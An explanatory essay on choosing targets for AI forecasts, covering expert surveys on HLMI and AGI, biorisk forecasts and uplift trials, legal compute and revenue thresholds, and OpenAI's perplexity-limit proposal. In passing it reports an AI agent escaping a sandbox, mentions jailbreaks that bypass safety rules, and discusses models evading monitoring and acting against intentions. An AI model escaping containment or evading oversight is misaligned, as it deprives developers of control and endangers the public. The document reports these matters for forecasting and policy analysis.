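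| Accidents in service | Operators put a system that sometimes fails into wide use | Deployment | How many miles will driverless cars cover in 2028, and how many people will they injure per million miles? |
| Job loss | AI becomes cheaper than workers, firms adopt it, and demand doesn't grow enough to make up for it | Adoption | What share of bookkeepers' hours will firms hand over to agents by 2030? |
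| Financial instability | AI companies borrow against revenue that doesn't arrive | Investment | How much will they owe at the end of 2027 for each dollar of yearly revenue? |

The number of accidents depends on how much people use a system as well as how often it fails. If Waymo's mileage grows fivefold and its crash rate per mile halves, the number of crashes still rises to 2.5 times its previous level. For financial instability, a forecaster may not need a view on capability, since lenders can lose money on a technology that works.

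### What the usual timeline targets measure

Most published timelines give a date for a general milestone instead of starting from a decision. Milestones with similar names often measure different variables.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI therefore depends on cost as well as capability, so a machine that could do every job but cost ten times a person's wage wouldn't count.

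*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that also used the abbreviation HLMI, but for "human-level machine intelligence". Its definition requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. Dates from the two surveys therefore can't be compared directly.

| Target | What has to be true | Variables it includes |
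|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2019 survey | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | Capability |
| HLMI, Grace surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Capability, unit economics |
| Full automation of labor, Grace surveys | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Capability, unit economics |
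| AGI, LEAP panel | A commercial system beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Capability, unit economics, deployment |
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Impact |
| AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits | Unit economics, adoption |

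The grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularized the term "transformative AI" in 2016. As a forecasting target, it suits people who want to know when the world will change, but it gives them little warning, because no one can be sure the milestone has passed until the change is under way. Its timing also depends on much besides AI, such as how quickly governments let companies use the technology.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to place AI's impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave an average chance of 35% to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 together amount to a 35% chance of an impact at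 least as great as agriculture's.

The same panel's AGI forecast implies only about a 20% chance by 2039, a quarter of the 80% the median expert gave to AGI this century. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is an average and the other combines medians. But they suggest some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets a strict definition of AGI, so a government that prepares only for AGI could be late.

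The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit suits a contract because accountants can check it. But Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so profits of that size don't require AGI. A developer could also build AGI and lose money on it for years. In 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

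### Sixty-nine years between two questions

In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Both dates are about feasibility, because Grace and colleagues put the same instruction in both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." People sometimes mistakenly quote the later date as the time when AI will actually take over jobs.

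The definitions give little reason for the two forecasts to differ. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. They asked about HLMI on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but left this assumption out of the question about all occupations. Before that question, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and forecast adoption.

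The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation appears in more than one year's survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. In 2022 the forecasts were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. A year later, they were 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation.

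The researchers asked in two ways when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and got different answers. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by given years, and the rest estimated the years by which HLMI would have a given probability. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight.

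The survey also asked when AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 50% date was 27 years away, or about 2050. As a group, the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task about three years before they could solve such a problem. That makes little sense, but the mathematics question was a better target than HLMI because events could prove the forecast wrong. AI settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, about 24 years ahead of the forecast.

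The 2023 survey results are probably still the latest published. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that a 2024 edition was complete and its results were coming soon. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, had not listed those results on its blog by May 2026, and Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 figures that April. The 2047 forecast therefore reflects opinions from before the first reasoning models.

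### Biological risk and a test that AI passed early

Under this rule, forecasts of misuse risk should target capability and access. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, made the most thorough attempt to connect the two to a risk. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

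The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various capabilities. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Over ten years, a 0.3% annual risk adds up to about 3%, and a 1.5% risk to about 14%.

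Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030. The researchers then ran it with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably met another of the study's conditions.

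In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, after o3 had passed the test. The median answer was still 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the earlier conditional forecast implied, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were different people, so this doesn't prove that the earlier group would have stayed at 0.3%, but it suggests that people don't always apply a conditional forecast once its condition has come true.

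There was also good reason to doubt that the test measured the right thing, because it measures how well a model answers questions, whereas an attacker would have to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied people doing laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly chose which of them could use leading AI models, with some safeguards removed, as well as the internet.

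Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete them. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, and superforecasters were the closest, with 16%. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after Parry and colleagues showed them the results.

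The trial is weaker evidence of safety than these percentages suggest. They represent four and five people, and the confidence interval for AI's effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without it. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable, so it can't show how much help a novice would get today.

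A repeat of the trial with current models would still be a better target than another written test. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what results would change their minds. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, the median forecaster would put the annual outbreak risk at 0.7%. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

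GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also bases its risk estimate on what people could do with AI. If AI let an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker caused an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. The death estimate therefore depends on the assumed severity as much as on what AI can do.

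### Models that the public can't use

Adoption forecasts miss models that a developer does not release widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. A survey of American workers that month would have found almost nobody using it, but a thief who stole the model or an employee who misused it could have done serious damage.

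A model can also cause trouble before its developer releases it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

Internal use matters for timelines too, because a company that uses its best models for research may build the next ones sooner. METR estimated that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which public adoption figures would not have shown. Some people expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy and others are skeptical, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

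Outsiders can rarely check a forecast of internal use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic without the evidence behind it. Companies' own targets are also hard to check. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that by then the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI working with its own researchers. This changed the target from a capability to a level of internal use, and nobody could show that OpenAI had missed the new target, because they didn't say what fraction would be significant.

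A forecaster can do better by naming an outside judge. For example, the forecast could be "By the end of 2027, METR or another independent evaluator will publish an estimate that AI has at least tripled the speed of progress at a leading developer." Even if AI had sped up progress that much, this forecast could turn out false because companies stopped letting evaluators in, so it should be conditional on at least one company allowing a review.

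### The case for adoption and safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's dangers, like its benefits, arise mostly when people put it to use. A model that could mismanage a power grid harms nobody until a utility connects it to one. In the meantime, the utility can test it, regulators can set rules, and engineers can keep a manual override.

The ninth wave of the LEAP survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, gives this view some support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens by then, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For experts,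 this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031.

The panelists most often expected the cause to be an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Errors in infrastructure, military accidents and transport accidents all require someone to deploy the system first, while hackers and terrorists only need access to a model.

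The risk from misuse also depends on how many people have access to a capability. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the risk has been low because only a few hundred people have top-level training in virology and none of them has wanted to start a pandemic. If one person in ten million would try, the expected number of such people is 0.00003 among 300 experts, but 30 among 300 million users of a chatbot with the same skills. A forecast that a model will have expert-level skills is therefore of little use for estimating misuse risk without a forecast of how many people can get the model to use them.

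Williams and colleagues found that safeguards could matter almost as much as capability. The median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their leading models closed and protected them against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Those measures removed about nine tenths of the added risk. DNA screening doesn't involve AI, so a forecast of biological risk should include the chance that legislatures require it. The forecast should also include the chance that a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which would defeat the safeguards on closed models.

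The best evidence against relying on adoption alone comes from the same LEAP wave, in which panelists forecast several risks under slow and rapid scenarios for AI capability in 2030. The institute uses the same scenarios in its economic surveys.

| Median expert forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
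| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050, but raises cybercrime losses by only about half. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expect them to more than double even if AI stays a modest assistant. An agency planning for fraud should therefore pay most attention to how criminals use existing tools, while one planning for a catastrophe needs a capability forecast.

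The experts also thought rapid progress would raise AI's share of this century's catastrophic risk from roughly 30% to 67%, and would bring a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest economies became authoritarian by 2040. These are judgments about unprecedented events. A world where AI advances quickly probably also differs in other ways from one where it advances slowly, so not all of the difference in risk is due to capability.

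### Thresholds in law

LEAP's panelists also gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because Anthropic had already released the models. But a company forecasting government interference with its products would want to count it.

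Forecasts can also target the thresholds that existing laws use to decide which companies they cover. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large developers of advanced models and sets its threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and places its heaviest duties on those that also have more than $500 million in revenue.

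Legislators' thresholds for computing power and revenue don't measure capability. Investment buys computing power, and revenue mostly reflects adoption. Legislators still have good reasons to use these thresholds, because a company can look up both numbers and a court can check them, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. Revenue also helps legislators judge how much paperwork a company can afford.

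Revenue is a poor guide to which company has the most dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company that kept to such a plan could train the most capable model and still fall below a revenue threshold.

The computing threshold has a different weakness. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2026, an equally capable one would take 10²⁵ about two years later, and its developer would escape the law. As chips get cheaper, more companies would also cross the line with models that are no longer near the frontier. So a forecast that ten companies will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2028 may be easy to make, but it wouldn't show how many of them had a dangerous model.

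SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. If the office published even the number of these assessments and their main conclusions, forecasters would have a source for internal use, a variable they now mostly have to guess.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

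In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit closer to capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. A model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

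and its perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train it on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the mathematical model gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

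Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models approach that level. He therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to the methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning. He is targeting an early capability that he thinks makes later, unknown ones likely.

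Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea on 30 November. Constantin reports that they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three problems with using loss as a limit, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

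Loss does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

A developer could also easily change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable. Limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

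Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 840. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.84. If the other splits it into 1,200, its loss per token is 0.70, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead and testing their models on the same text.

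These objections are more damaging to a limit than to a forecast. A forecaster only needs loss to keep moving with capability, and until now developers have had little reason to break that link, but a limit would give them one. The computing threshold in SB 53 has the same problem, although it counts computing power used for reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are better targets for forecasting loss of control because they are closer to what has to happen before a developer loses control, but they are much harder to measure, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

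Loss is at least easy to extrapolate. If GPT-4 finished training around the middle of 2022 and the model with a loss of 0.76 around the start of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 in the middle of 2027. Pachocki's post describes a steep acceleration in 2026, so the date could be earlier. But nobody can yet forecast when a company will reach the limit, because Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.
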